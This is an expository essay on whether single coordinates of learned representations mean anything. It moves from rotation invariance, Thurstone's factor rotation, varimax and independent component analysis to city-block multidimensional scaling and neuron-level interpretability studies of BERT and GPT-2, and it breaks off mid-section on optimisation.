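# Do individual coordinates of learned representations carry meaning? From multidimensional scaling and INDSCAL to neural network features

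## What would make a coordinate meaningful

A learned representation is a table of numbers that a statistical method or neural network produces from data. Each row describes one item, such as an image, a word or a sentence, and each column holds one number for every item. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a single column means anything. Some treat columns as measurements, where one might measure size and another sentiment. Others hold that only the arrangement of the items as points in a space carries information, and that the columns are just one of infinitely many coordinate systems for describing that arrangement. Neuroscientists have the same dispute about single cells. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) contrasts cells that fire for one particular person or object with cells that respond to several aspects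 of a task at once.

A coordinate can seem to mean one thing in one dataset and something else in another. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the sentences that scored highest on number 221 in different datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which on its own would suggest that the coordinate tracks song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with a date and reported an event, and among sentences from novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

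The column could still track something broader that appears as songs in one collection and dates in another. The second test is stronger evidence against meaningful columns. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in the ten top-scoring sentences for each column, and both found one for 20 of 25 columns (80%). For random mixtures of all 768 columns, they found a pattern in 27 of 33 cases (82%). Sets of ten sentences drawn at random showed one only 14% of the time. The patterns are therefore real, but they are not specific to the columns. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences at the far end of almost any line through the space have something in common. The sample is small and covers only one layer in detail, but random mixtures are the right control. Anyone who claims that a column has a meaning has to show that a random mixture of columns would not have done as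 well.

### Points, directions and rotations

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual practice of recording a layer's activity in a table R, with a row for each of N inputs and a column for each of the layer's D units. Each column is a *coordinate*, or *axis*, and each row is a point in D-dimensional space.

A *direction* is a list of D weights whose squares add up to one, and an item's score along it is the weighted sum of the item's coordinates. A coordinate is a direction that gives weight 1 to one column and 0 to the rest. The *Euclidean distance* between two items is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

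A *rotation* replaces the table's columns with mixtures of them while keeping every Euclidean distance between rows. It multiplies the table by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I, the identity matrix. (Such matrices also include mirror reflections, which make no difference here.) Distances stay the same because the squared distance between rows x and y after the rotation is (x − y)QQᵀ(x − y)ᵀ, which equals the original squared distance, (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ.

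Four points are enough to see what follows. Turn them 45 degrees about the origin:

| Item | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The rotation changes every coordinate but leaves every Euclidean distance the same: 1.41 between neighbours and 2 between opposite points. Suppose someone had named the first column "size" because A scored high, C scored low, and B and D fell in the middle. After the rotation, the first column groups A with D and B with C, so the name no longer fits. The size information now lies along the diagonal, as an equal mixture of the two new columns. A method whose only input is the Euclidean distances fits both versions equally well, so it can't give a reason to call either pair of axes the true one.

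Multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of dissimilarities into points on a map, is in its common Euclidean form a method of this kind. TIBCO's *Multidimensional Scaling Introductory Overview*, a software manual, warns users that the orientation of the axes is arbitrary. It suggests regressing a variable of interest on the coordinates instead, which amounts to looking for a direction. (City-block distance, which adds up the coordinate differences without squaring them, does change under the turn.)

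### How much freedom a method leaves

A method can leave more freedom than rotation, or less. Word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text, can illustrate the whole range. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) starts from the fact that several popular embedding methods approximate a table of word statistics by a product UV, where V holds the word vectors and U holds vectors for contexts. Only the product affects the fit, so replacing V with CV and U with UC⁻¹, for any invertible matrix C, leaves the fit unchanged. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the same freedom for a probabilistic version of word2vec, a well-known embedding method.

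An invertible map can stretch and shear the space, so the fit leaves undetermined not only the axes but also which words lie close together. Carrington and colleagues point out that researchers often tune an exponent that rescales the word vectors to improve scores on word-similarity tests. This tuning selects among solutions that fit the text equally well, so part of one embedding's lead over another may come from an arbitrary choice.

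Constraints remove the freedom in steps. If the rows of V must be orthogonal and have length one, only rotations remain. This fixes distances and angles, and with 300 dimensions it cuts the number of free parameters from 90,000 to 44,850. If the columns of U must also be orthogonal, be ordered from longest to shortest, and each have a positive first entry, only one solution remains, provided no two columns have the same length.

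| What the method leaves free | What the fit settles | Can one column have a meaning of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Which weighted sums are available | No |
| Any rotation | Distances and angles as well | No |
| Order, sign and scale of the columns | The pattern of each column across items | Yes, possibly |

Only in the last row are the axes *identified*. The remaining freedoms there are harmless: a column that has moved to another position, flipped its sign or changed its units still ranks the items the same way or in exact reverse. (Stretching columns by different amounts does alter distances, so the last row is not strictly a special case of the one above it.)

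For methods in the second row, the usual advice is not to interpret single columns. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that rotating the embeddings in its prediction model leaves the predictions unchanged, and concludes that researchers should interpret predictive performance and structural relationships rather than coordinate values.

What a method's axes mean depends on how it reaches the last row. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* gets there by fixing a few context vectors at set values, and any other choice of the right number of vectors would work. This is useful for comparing two fits number by number, but the axes then reflect the choice of fixed words. Identification is stronger when rotating the axes would make the fit to the data *worse*. The axes then reflect the data and the model together, not only a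 convention for choosing among equally good solutions.

### Three claims that come apart

People who call an axis "meaningful" may be claiming that the method or architecture fixes it, that it recurs, or that it is interpretable. An axis recurs if one with the same pattern of responses appears in an independently trained network or in a brain. It is interpretable if it tracks a property a person can name and passes a test for that property. De Varda and colleagues distinguish recurrence from interpretability. Interpretability requires an outside target, such as sentiment or grammatical number, while recurrence can be tested by comparing two systems without any notion of meaning.

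A network's architecture can fix axes regardless of the data. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that in a network with two purely linear layers, the second layer can undo any rotation of the first, so a unit could stand for anything. Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately between layers. A common one sets negative numbers to zero. Applied to point D before the turn, it changes (0, −1) to (0, 0). Applied after the turn, it changes (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0), which becomes (0.5, −0.5) when turned back. The results differ, so the second layer can no longer simply undo the rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a *privileged basis*. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides direct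 evidence of the effect. When the activation functions were built around a different set of axes, the activations clustered around those axes instead.

An axis fixed by the architecture may still not recur when the model is retrained. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of the language model GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting points. They examined the hidden units immediately after an elementwise nonlinearity, where the architecture fixes every axis. For each of the 98,304 units in one copy, they found the best-correlated unit in each other copy over 100 million tokens of text, then subtracted the best correlation obtained with randomly mixed units. Only 1,253 units exceeded that baseline by more than 0.5. The cut-off is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but no reasonable cut-off would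 count most units as recurring. The other units' activations typically had a bell-shaped distribution, without the rare, strong responses expected from a unit that detects something specific.

An axis can also be interpretable because someone put it there. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, took trained word embeddings and a list of words labelled positive or negative, and learned a rotation that separated the two groups along coordinate 1. On a public test of sentiment strength, ranking words by that coordinate alone beat every competing system. But the choice of coordinate 1 was arbitrary, and the rotation left all Euclidean distances unchanged. Sentiment lined up with that coordinate because of the labelled rotation, not because of the embedding method or the text, and a new embedding would have no such coordinate until someone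 repeated the procedure with labels.

Recurrence is harder to find on its own, but it does occur without each of the other two. Principal components, the successive directions of greatest variance in a dataset, can recur without meaning. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn's finding that data that vary smoothly over time or space yield wave-shaped components, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Unrelated datasets can therefore produce nearly identical axes, so this agreement is not evidence of a shared rhythm. Recurrence can also occur without a fixing mechanism. De Varda and colleagues find some agreement between language models on the axes of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, although no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it.

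The claims are separate, but evidence for one can make another more likely. The few GPT-2 units that recurred usually had a clear interpretation, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current word, or medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of such units stay universal from one stage of training to the next, and that removing them noticeably raises the model's prediction error. Recurrence is therefore a decent way to find units worth studying further.

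### Meaning without purity or monopoly

Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. De Varda and colleagues argue that the axis of a polysemantic unit need not be arbitrary, because a unit can respond to many things and still be far more selective for some of them than a random direction would be.

A unit can respond to several properties and still track one of them much more closely than any coordinate of a random rotation would. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and the best weighted sum of them accounts for 80% of the variation in positive sentiment. The squared correlations between sentiment and the 1,000 coordinates then add up to 0.8, and a rotation changes only how that total is divided among the coordinates. After a random rotation, a typical coordinate correlates with sentiment at about 0.03, and the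 best of the thousand at about 0.1. Now suppose one of the original units correlates at 0.5 with each of positive sentiment, French text and the presence of digits. Calling it "the sentiment unit" would be a mistake, but it tracks sentiment about five times as closely as the best coordinate of the random rotation. Real layers have correlated units of unequal variance, so the figures would differ, but the same reasoning applies.

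A column can be meaningful even if other columns carry the same property. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews and found one unit among 4,096 that separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy to 92.88%. Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

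Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed that the inference goes too far. When they deleted the unit and retrained the classifier, accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a second dataset, classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one built on the sentiment unit alone. Because this compares 100 units with one, it doesn't show that the sentiment unit is no better than a random direction, but it does refute the idea that sentiment is stored only there. A strongly predictive unit did reappear when they trained the network again, with its sign reversed, which is one of the harmless freedoms.

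### What depends on the answer

If a network's axes were arbitrary, interpreting its units one by one would be a waste of effort. A list of what each unit responds to would describe random directions, and a list made after rotating the axes would describe the network equally well. Researchers would have to look for meaningful directions or larger subspaces instead.

If the axes are not arbitrary, many standard tools for comparing networks with each other or with brains miss meaningful information, because they give the same score however one rotates the systems. Representational similarity analysis, for example, reduces each system to its table of pairwise distances. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, object that such methods disregard what individual neurons respond to. The methods would treat two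 systems related like the two columns of the four-point table as identical, even if every unit in one responded to a single contrast and every unit in the other to a blend of two.

The order of units in a network is arbitrary, so a comparison between networks should not depend on it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that a measure unaffected by rotation is also unaffected by reordering, which is a reasonable argument for distance-based measures. But these measures also ignore rotations that mix the units together. A measure that matches each unit in one network to its closest counterpart in the other can ignore order and still compare individual units. Rotation tests on trained networks use this kind of matching to estimate how much the distance-based measures miss.

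## Choosing axes after the fit by factor rotation and independent components

Psychologists ran into arbitrary axes in the 1930s, when they tried to work out which mental abilities lie behind people's scores on tests. *Factor analysis* explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved quantities, the factors. Each test has a *loading* on each factor, a number for how strongly that factor affects the score. In Thurstone (1934), *The Vectors of Mind*, the text of a presidential address to the American Psychological Association, the central theorem is that the table of loadings times its own transpose reproduces the correlations between tests, within sampling error. Call the table L. Then for any rotation Q,

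(LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LQQᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ

The same is true of covariances. Every rotation of the loadings fits equally well, so we cannot choose one set of factors over another from the correlations alone.

Thurstone asked 1,300 people to think of someone they knew well and underline the adjectives that described that person in a list of sixty. Five factors accounted for the correlations among the adjectives. The data determined the number of factors but not the orientation of the axes, because five perpendicular axes account for the correlations equally well in any orientation. Thurstone therefore called the individual factors "without fundamental psychological significance" and looked instead at clusters of points, such as "friendly", "congenial", "generous" and "cheerful", which lie close together however one turns the axes.

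The same freedom complicated the debate about intelligence. Charles Spearman held that a single general ability, *g*, contributes to all intellectual tasks. Thurstone reanalysed twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman and found two clusters, one of verbal tests and one of perceptual tests. Brown had taken the perceptual cluster to represent *g* and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and attribute the rest to perception.

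### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone then proposed choosing the rotation that leaves as many loadings as possible at zero, which he called *simple structure*. *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) lists the rules. Every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have at least as many zeros as there are factors. For any two factors, several tests should load on one and not the other, and few tests should load on both. With four or more factors, several tests should load on neither of the two.

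Plotting any two factors gives a quick check for simple structure. If it exists, the points form two streaks radiating from the origin, and the axes should run along the streaks. If the points fill a disc evenly, no placement of the axes is convincing. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes Thurstone making this point.

Rotating by hand took weeks or even months, and the investigator's expectations could steer every step. Kaiser (1958), in *The varimax criterion for analytic rotation in factor analysis*, handed the job to a computer. *Varimax* picks the rotation that maximises

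V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ lᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ lᵢⱼ² )² ]

where lᵢⱼ is the rotated loading of test i on factor j, and p is the number of tests. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a column has a few big loadings and many near zero. An earlier criterion, quartimax, amounts to doing the same for rows. A commentary from Psychometrika, the journal that published Kaiser's paper, explains the drawback: quartimax lets every test load heavily on the same factor, so it often produces a general factor. Kaiser's usual version of varimax also rescales each row to length one first, so that every test has equal weight.

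Here are invented loadings for four tests, before and after a varimax rotation, which in this case is a turn of 45 degrees:

| Test | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reading | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Algebra | 0.57 | −0.42 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Both versions imply a correlation of 0.58 between vocabulary and reading, and of 0.32 between vocabulary and arithmetic. Without rescaling the rows, V is 0.008 before rotation and 0.152 after it. An analyst would see Spearman's *g* plus a contrast between words and numbers in the first version, but two separate abilities and no *g* in the second. The correlations support both interpretations equally, so the only basis for choosing between them is the preference for columns with large and near-zero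 loadings.

### Classical scaling and the order of its axes

Multidimensional scaling starts from dissimilarities rather than correlations, but its oldest standard form arrives at the same indeterminacy. Classical scaling, which also goes by the name of the psychologist Warren Torgerson, has three steps:

1. Square every distance.
2. Double-centre the table: from each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½.
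3. Find the eigenvectors of the new table with the largest eigenvalues, and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. These are the columns of coordinates.

The second step works because the squared distance between points x and y equals |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. Centring removes the first two terms, and the factor −½ leaves x·y, the scalar product of the two positions measured from the centre of the cloud. The new table is therefore XXᵀ, where X holds the coordinates, and XQ gives the same table for any rotation Q. Harshman (1972), in *PARAFAC2*, accordingly describes the axes of ordinary scaling as arbitrary. (Harshman's own remedy was to drop rotation criteria such as varimax and fit tables from several occasions or people together.)

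Eigenvectors usually give one definite set of axes because, like principal components, they are ordered by variance. Using these axes is a convention for displaying the map and doesn't affect how well it fits. For the four points A to D of the previous section, this convention doesn't determine the axes. Double-centring gives a matrix with 1 for each point with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. Its two non-zero eigenvalues are both 2, so any two perpendicular directions in the map can serve as the axes.

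When the eigenvalues differ, the axes depend on which items the researcher included. Suppose people judge the dissimilarity of animals by size and ferocity, with equal weight, and both vary equally across the animals in the study. If the bigger animals also tend to be fiercer, even slightly, the first axis is an equal mixture of size and ferocity, and the second is the difference between them. Neither axis matches size or ferocity alone, although those are the attributes people were judging. If the smaller animals tend to be fiercer instead, the two axes swap order.

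### Independent sources and the shape of a cloud

Researchers in signal processing found a condition under which data can determine the rotation. In the textbook example, two people talk in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. This can be written as x = As, where s holds the voices, A the unknown weights and x the recordings. Correlations only partly determine s. One can *whiten* the recordings, or transform them into uncorrelated columns of equal variance, but any rotation of whitened columns is also white. *An introduction to independent component analysis* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) shows that covariances leave this rotation undetermined.

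*Independent component analysis* (ICA), as Comon (1994) defined it in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, looks for columns that are not just uncorrelated but as close as possible to statistically independent. Columns are independent when the value of one gives no information about the others. Comon proved that the axes are fully identified if the sources are independent, the mixing is invertible and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The only independent columns one can form from the recordings are then the sources themselves, up to order, sign and scale.

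The proof relies on the older Darmois–Skitovich theorem, as Theis (2004) notes in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, any variable that enters both sums must be Gaussian. A rotation that mixes non-Gaussian sources therefore cannot give independent columns. The sources can include one Gaussian, because after whitening it must lie along the only direction perpendicular to all the others.

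Gaussian sources are the exception because their cloud is round. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with unit variance is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so its contours are circles and it looks the same after every rotation. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. The joint density of two independent Laplace sources with unit variance is proportional to exp(−√2(|x| + |y|)), and its contours are diamonds with their corners on the axes. An extreme value of one source usually coincides with an ordinary value of the other, so the outlying points form Thurstone's streaks along the axes.

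*Kurtosis* measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, a Laplace distribution 6 and a uniform distribution 1.8. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a Gaussian. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) states that if x and y are independent with unit variance, and a² + b² = 1, the excess kurtosis of ax + by is a⁴ times that of x plus b⁴ times that of y. For two Laplace sources, this gives 3 along either source and 1.5 along the diagonal between them. For two Gaussian sources, it gives zero in every direction. Mixing makes a distribution more Gaussian, so one can look for the sources along the least Gaussian directions.

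### Varimax as statistical inference

In 1956 T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are Gaussian. Textbooks have repeated the result ever since, usually alongside the remark that rotated factors are easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that the two claims are compatible once one drops the Gaussian assumption. When the columns of a table have fixed length, the second term of Kaiser's varimax criterion is constant, so varimax maximises the sum of fourth powers of the entries. For centred factors of equal variance, this is the same as maximising their total kurtosis, so varimax does much the same thing as ICA.

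Rohe and Zeng's theorem requires factors that are independent of one another and have kurtosis above 3, and items drawn independently from the same distribution. Under those conditions, principal components followed by varimax recover the original factors up to order and sign. A further theorem, with added assumptions about the tails and the noise, extends the result to large noisy tables. Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has kurtosis above 3. For example, a factor with mean zero that is non-zero for only one item in ten has a kurtosis of at least 10. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was unknowingly checking the condition that lets data determine the rotation.

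This shows that the choice of rotation is not always arbitrary. The low-dimensional approximation still fits equally well under every rotation, but an assumption about how the factors are distributed singles out one of them. The analyst can check whether that assumption is plausible by looking for streaks. Rohe and Zeng found clear streaks in 300,000 *New York Times* articles described by which of 102,660 words they contained, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, shows that even when the assumption holds, whether varimax succeeds depends on the sample size, the number of factors and how far the kurtosis exceeds that of a Gaussian.

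### Simple or independent, but meaningful?

Simplicity and independence can select different axes for the same data, as with the four points A to D. In their original position, half of the coordinates are zero, so varimax selects these axes. But the two columns are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. After the 45-degree turn, the coordinates differ only in sign, and the sign of one gives no information about the sign of the other. ICA therefore selects the turned axes. The independent columns have a kurtosis of 1, far below 3, so Rohe and Zeng's guarantee does not apply. We cannot tell from the four points alone which pair of columns, if either, corresponds to something real.

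A better test uses data whose true factors are known in advance. Thurstone took three basic measurements of each of thirty imaginary boxes, computed 26 nonlinear functions of these measurements, and ran a factor analysis on the results. He recovered the three measurements by rotating the axes by hand, knowing how he had made the data. According to Browne, varimax fails to recover them, and so does direct quartimin, a well-known method that allows correlated factors. They fail because only three of the 26 variables depend on a single factor, and these criteria work best when every variable does, not because the functions are nonlinear. So the standard formula for simplicity can miss a set of axes that is interpretable and even satisfies Thurstone's idea of simple structure.

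Independence is an especially doubtful assumption for mental abilities, since scores on mental tests nearly always correlate positively. In a set of nine tests that Thurstone took from W. P. Alexander, the verbal and performance clusters were not at right angles. If the two abilities are correlated, no pair of uncorrelated factors can match both. Browne considers *oblique* rotation, which lets factors correlate, more appropriate in most practical situations, though varimax still dominated in leading psychology journals when he wrote.

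The choice of items also matters. Thurstone advised researchers to include several similar tests of each kind, which helps measure an ability reliably but also helps create clusters. Kaiser hoped that varimax factors would stay the same when the set of tests changed, and proved this for a special case with two factors. The *Psychometrika* commentary points out that the result fails with more than two clusters. Heavy tails can also come from a few unusual items. Rohe and Zeng discarded 12 of their first 50 principal components because a few articles dominated them.

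ICA also returns components for any table, even one of pure noise. In *Independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen (2013) complains that researchers often report components without any validation. He recommends running the analysis on separate datasets, such as recordings from different people, and testing whether a component reappears more closely than it would if the rotation after whitening were random. This test of recurrence is sound, and it is more useful than checking for independence, since ICA often works reasonably well when the sources are somewhat dependent. But it can't establish what a component means, because artefacts in brain recordings, which researchers routinely use ICA to remove, can also recur from person to person. Telling an artefact from brain activity, or verbal ability from practice at taking tests, requires evidence from outside the table.

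## City-block distance and L1 penalties in multidimensional scaling

Rotation criteria such as varimax choose the axes after the map is finished. Some psychologists instead changed the distance formula so that some axes would fit people's judgements better than others. City-block distance, or *L1 distance*, is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences between two points, and rotating the axes under it usually makes the map fit the judgements worse. An *L1 penalty* is a term added to the fitting objective, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates themselves. With an L1 penalty on a Euclidean map, every rotation fits the judgements equally well, and the penalty selects the axes by favouring coordinates near zero.

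### Adding differences instead of squaring them

Multidimensional scaling has mostly used Euclidean distance, and *Confidence Sets for Multidimensional Scaling* (2025) still defines the method in Euclidean terms. In 1950 the psychologist Fred Attneave considered the alternative that someone comparing two objects might notice each difference separately and add the differences up. Frank (2006), in *Feature network models for proximity data*, quotes Attneave's argument that one frame of reference is as good as another if differences combine as they do in Euclidean space, whereas adding them "implies a unique set of psychological axes".

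Both rules are special cases of the Minkowski distance:

d(x, y) = ( Σₖ |xₖ − yₖ|^r )^(1/r)

Setting r = 1 gives city-block distance and r = 2 gives Euclidean distance. As r grows, the largest single difference counts for more, and in the limit it alone determines the distance (the *supremum* distance). *REFRESH*, a paper on models of how people categorize things, explains that many such models also give each term a weight.

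Roger Shepard ran two experiments in 1964 to find out whether the right distance formula depends on how easily people can pick out the separate properties of an object. The objects differed in size and orientation. City-block distance accounted better than Euclidean distance for how similar people judged the objects to be and how readily they extended a response from one object to another.

Wendell Garner later built this idea into a general distinction. Dimensions are *separable* if people can attend to one and ignore the other, as with the size and brightness of a square. They are *integral* if people tend to perceive them as a whole, as with the hue and saturation of a colour patch. Garner's best-known test uses reaction times and needs no map. In the procedure, which Burns describes in *Garner Interference Is Not Solely Driven By Stimulus Uncertainty*, people sort stimuli by one dimension,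 first while nothing else varies and then while a second, irrelevant dimension varies too. The irrelevant variation slows them down if the dimensions are integral.

*Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* lists other signs that tend to agree with this test. People sort integral stimuli by overall similarity and separable stimuli by single dimensions, and they learn to attend to the relevant dimension more efficiently when the dimensions are separable. Without this agreement, a small difference in fit between two distance formulas would be weak evidence.

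### Splitting a colour across two patches

In 1968, Hyman and Well's *Perceptual separability and spatial models* tested what happens when lightness and saturation, which normally belong to the same patch of colour, belong to different patches. Some cards had one red patch that varied in both properties. Others had two red patches, with only lightness varying on the left and only saturation on the right. Further sets showed circles with one radius drawn in, and varied the circle's size and the radius's angle either within one circle or across two.

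Each set had eight cards. The experimenter placed one card, the standard, at the left end of a board, and participants slid the other seven closer to it the more similar they looked. Each card served as the standard in turn. Hyman and Well turned the positions into dissimilarities, applied classical scaling and rebuilt Euclidean distances from the first two columns of coordinates. If someone judges in a Euclidean way, the rebuilt distances differ from the judgements only by random error. If someone adds the differences in the two properties, the rebuilt distances are too long for pairs that differ in one property and too short for pairs that differ in both.

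Hyman and Well summarised this pattern in a score that should be 0 for a perfectly consistent Euclidean judge and 4 for a perfectly consistent adder. The table gives the median scores. The second experiment used new participants and fewer sessions, and most participants saw no more than three cards at a time.

| What varied on the cards | First experiment | Second experiment, same procedure | Second experiment, three cards at a time |
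|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness and saturation of one patch | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Lightness of one patch, saturation of another | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Size and angle within one circle | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Size of one circle, angle in another | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The colour results are the most informative because both rows use the same two properties and differ only in where those properties are placed. A high score supports both that people added differences and that they did so along the lightness and saturation axes, since adding differences along the diagonals between those axes would produce roughly the opposite pattern of errors.

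The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. After many sessions, several participants noticed that the circles had only four sizes and four angles, and one of them counted steps. The second experiment made this harder, and the scores fell in the three-card version. A weakness of the second experiment is that Hyman and Well left out 8 of the 24 participants because the assistant who tested them had worked erratically, though they report that the excluded data pointed the same way. They concluded that noise pushes judgements towards the Euclidean pattern and that people's ways of combining differences lie on a continuum.

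Later evidence suggests that the city-block rule for separable dimensions is a tendency rather than a strict law. Shepard (1986), in *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*, acknowledged that new experiments by Robert Nosofsky appeared to contradict the rule. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, still held that generalisation follows one of two metrics, depending on how the dimensions are related.

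When Euclidean distance fits well, the distances give no evidence about whether people have preferred axes. *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions* accordingly examines separately whether pitch and loudness are psychologically privileged dimensions of sound and whether they combine in an integral way. Aulet and Lourenco found that Euclidean distance best describes how people compare arrays of dots that vary in number and total area. Their result is good evidence that people perceive the two together, but number could still be a meaningful axis in some other task.

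### Why turning the axes changes the fit

For the four points A to D, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the effect of a 45-degree turn is easy to calculate:

| Pair | Euclidean, before and after | City-block, before | City-block, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, such as A and B | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Opposites, such as A and C | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

Before the rotation, the distance from A to B is |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2. Afterwards, the two points differ only in their first coordinate, so the distance is 1.41. If people judge all six pairs equally dissimilar, only the original position fits perfectly. If they judge opposites twice as dissimilar as neighbours, the rotated position fits perfectly, apart from the choice of units.

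The general reason is that the points at city-block distance 1 from the origin form a diamond with its corners on the axes. A linear map that preserves all city-block distances must carry this diamond onto itself, corner to corner, so it can only reorder the columns and reverse their signs. Shifting all the points together also preserves the distances, because they depend only on differences between coordinates. A 90-degree turn preserves them because it swaps two columns and reverses the sign of one, but a 45-degree turn changes them, as does stretching a single column.

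The same argument works for every Minkowski exponent from 1 upwards except 2, so Nosofsky's results do not by themselves undermine the idea that separable dimensions have fixed axes. The argument holds even if people do not add differences exactly, as long as they do not combine them in exactly the Euclidean way.

Ingwer Borg and Detlev Leutner (1983) asked 21 people to rate how different the two rectangles were in every pair from a set of 16, which combined four widths with four heights. Frank reports a two-dimensional city-block analysis of the averaged ratings. The horizontal axis roughly matched width and the vertical axis roughly matched height, although the analysis used only the ratings. The match was imperfect because steps in width tended to look larger for taller rectangles.

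Some psychologists had argued that people compare rectangles by area and shape instead. On a logarithmic scale, this is a 45-degree turn, because log area is log width plus log height, and the log of the width-to-height ratio is log width minus log height. A Euclidean map can't distinguish the two accounts. City-block distance can, but only if one assumes that people really do add differences. For any two numbers a and b,

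|a| + |b| = max( |a + b|, |a − b| )

In two dimensions, city-block distance along width and height equals supremum distance along the diagonals, area and shape, in suitable units. Someone who adds the differences in width and height would therefore give the same dissimilarity judgments as someone who notices only the larger of the differences in area and shape. Choosing between the two accounts requires other evidence about how people combine differences, for example from Garner's reaction-time test. *Was Euclid an Unnecessarily Sophisticated Psychologist?* (Arabie, 1991) includes such equivalences between metrics in a survey of city-block scaling.

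### When the columns can still change

For some arrangements of items, the distances allow more than one map even when the metric is certain. In their original position, A, B, C and D are all at city-block distance 2 from one another. These distances determine the diamond but not which item sits at which corner. The first column could contrast A with C, A with B or A with D, and all three maps fit perfectly. After the 45-degree turn, opposite items are farther apart than adjacent ones, so the distances determine which items are opposite.

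Frank discusses a less obvious kind of ambiguity that Jürgen Bortz described in 1974, the *partial isometry*. Suppose a map places animals by size and ferocity, and every animal in one group is both larger and fiercer than every animal in another. A city-block route from one group to the other can pass through a point H between them without getting longer, so the distance between two animals from different groups is the sum of their distances from H. If the larger animals' size and ferocity, both measured from H, are swapped, an animal at (3, 1) moves to (1, 3), but its distance from a smaller animal at (−1, −2) remains 7. Distances within each group also stay the same.

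The new map fits exactly as well as the old one, but its first column gives size for the small animals and ferocity for the large ones, so no single name fits the whole column. The same can happen with more than two groups if their ranges don't overlap on any axis. Wolfrum (1983), in *"Partial Isometric" Solutions*, adds that such ambiguities can arise with any Minkowski metric. Researchers can guard against them by including items that break the pattern, such as large tame animals and small fierce ones. A full grid of widths and heights, like the one Borg and Leutner used, includes such items automatically.

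### Finding the best map

Even when only one map fits best, a computer may not find it. Galiauskas (2015), in *Optimization Algorithms for Multidimensional Scaling with City-Block Distances and Their Parallelization*, writes the misfit as

Σᵢ<ⱼ ( Σₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ| − δᵢⱼ )²

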